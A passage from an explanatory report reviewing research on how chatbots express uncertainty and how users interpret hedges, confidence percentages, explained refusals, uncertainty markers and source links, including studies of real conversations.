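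The same dislike of doubt appears in the comparisons that developers use to train reward models. In several such datasets, Zhou and colleagues found that people chose replies containing expressions of doubt 9% less often than plain ones. They didn't favour expressions of certainty over plain statements. People may have rejected some of the doubtful replies because they were worse, since a writer who hedges may also know less.

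Expressing doubt doesn't always lower a model's ratings. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites an experiment in which appropriately expressed uncertainty increased trust, satisfaction and performance, compared with wording that was too confident or not confident enough.

### What do hedges and percentages mean to readers?

Readers mostly agree on how to treat "I'm certain" and "I'm not sure", but not on phrases in between. In the experiment with Marvin, some people relied on those phrases and others did not. Even if a model uses such a phrase consistently, one reader might check the answer while another accepts it.

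People also interpret percentages in different ways, even though percentages look more precise. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29 about confidence labels. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the reply that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

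These readings could lead to different decisions. Someone who sees "85%" beside an answer about a drug dose might think there is a 15% risk that the dose is wrong, or that the dose is right but some minor detail is wrong. Interviews with eight young people can't show how common each reading is, but they suggest that a label should make clear what its number measures.

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 5,151 people saw a chatbot's answers about gardening, maths or medicine. The answers came with different indicators of confidence or sources, or with none. The indicators had a small effect on how people rated the chatbot, but this effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

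### What makes an admission useful?

Giving a reason can make a refusal less annoying, as long as refusals are rare. When two of an assistant's 18 replies were refusals, explaining that it had found too little relevant information, or conflicting information, raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When four were refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Even explained refusals were far less popular than answers.

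People could not learn from either reason what information was missing or where they might find it. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) sets a higher standard for medical replies. On its 5-point scale, a generic "please consult a doctor" scores 2. Naming the source of the doubt, such as the lack of a chest X-ray, scores 3. A reply scores 5 only if it also separates what is established from what is only probable or possible and, where relevant, suggests a proportionate next step or explains why nothing can settle the question yet.

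The rubric is a proposal and doesn't show that such replies lead to better decisions. But the multiple-choice experiments give some reason to expect that they do, because readers who knew an answer was doubtful couldn't improve on it without another source. A patient who knows that an X-ray would settle the question can ask for one.

Explaining a model's doubt without offering a next step may achieve little. In an experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain. Explaining the AI's uncertainty made no difference to their confidence, which averaged 5.78 out of 7 with or without the explanation.

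Showing which part of an answer is doubtful can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more, without making them better at spotting its errors. Marking uncertain relations within an answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, possibly because they relied on the marks instead of checking for themselves.

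Pointing people to a source also helps only if they read it. In the medical experiment, participants said they had used the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some apparently read only the titles of the links.

### How far do the experiments apply to everyday use?

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 chatbot replies and the user's next message after each, taken from real conversations in which people asked their own questions. A language model sorted these messages by whether the user went along with the reply, asked for support or disputed it. When the reply contained something to check, users asked for support or disputed it 29% of the time.

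Both reactions were more common after replies that expressed uncertainty, with only a slight tilt towards asking for support. This doesn't show that the hedges caused either reaction, since models may hedge more on questions where people would query the answer anyway. The records also leave out anything users did outside the chat, such as searching the web. That is a serious gap, because Warren and colleagues found in a survey of 1,000 American AI users that people who check answers mostly rely on outside information and sources, not the chatbot's stated confidence.

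The experiments by Kim et al., Zhou et al., Steyvers et al. and Nahar et al. also used far more wrong answers (between 37% and 50%) than most people see in everyday use. All four took place in the United States and used set questions instead of people's own problems. Someone worried about their own symptoms might check an answer more carefully or be more eager to accept a reassuring one.

Another difference is that Marvin's users found out after every round whether it had been right, so they learned how far to trust its wording. Someone who asks a chatbot when a bridge opened may never discover that the date was wrong, and so has little chance to learn how far to trust the chatbot when it says "probably".
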